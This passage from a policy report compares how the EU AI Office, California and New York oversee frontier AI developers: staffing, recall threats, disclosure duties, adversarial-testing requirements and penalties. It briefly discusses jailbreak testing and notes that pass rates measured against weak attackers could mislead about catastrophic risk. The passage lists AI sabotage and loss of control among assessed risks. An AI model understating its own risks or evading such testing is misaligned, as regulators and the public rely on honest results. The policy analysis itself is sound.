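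It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in its evaluation unit. Agence Europe's earlier *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports 40 people working on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office also has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

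A team of thirty-six people can read Model Reports closely and commission a few evaluations, but it can't repeat the red-teaming of every leading model, especially now that developers release new versions every few weeks. The most practical use of such a small team is probably to pick a few claims on which a release depended and try to disprove them.

Some members of the European Parliament think the rules themselves fall short. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* covers a discussion prompted by Anthropic's Mythos. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, responded there by pointing to the access and fining powers due in August. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office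 to use its powers more actively.

The Commission has at least threatened to use its strongest enforcement power. In September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Developers would take the threat more seriously if they knew what jailbreak test result would lead to a recall.

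### California and New York

Two American states regulate the same companies mainly through disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they use outside parties to check the assessments and the mitigations. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The Act doesn't specifically require adversarial testing, and it doesn't say what kind of attacker to test against or what pass rate a model must meet.

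Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the California law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it sorts models into tiers by capability, much as the EU code does.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. It would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

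| | EU Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Required | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |
| Detailed test results | Go to the AI Office | No general duty to submit them | No general duty to submit them |
| Public disclosure | Summary, where necessary | Framework, and a report with each new model | Similar to California |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

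For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be €600 million. But the public may learn more under California's law, because its duty to publish doesn't depend on whether a summary is "necessary".

California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A jailbreak rate measured against a very weak attacker could be accurate and still mislead readers about that risk. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that says plainly who its test attacker was and how long that attacker had probably faces little legal risk.
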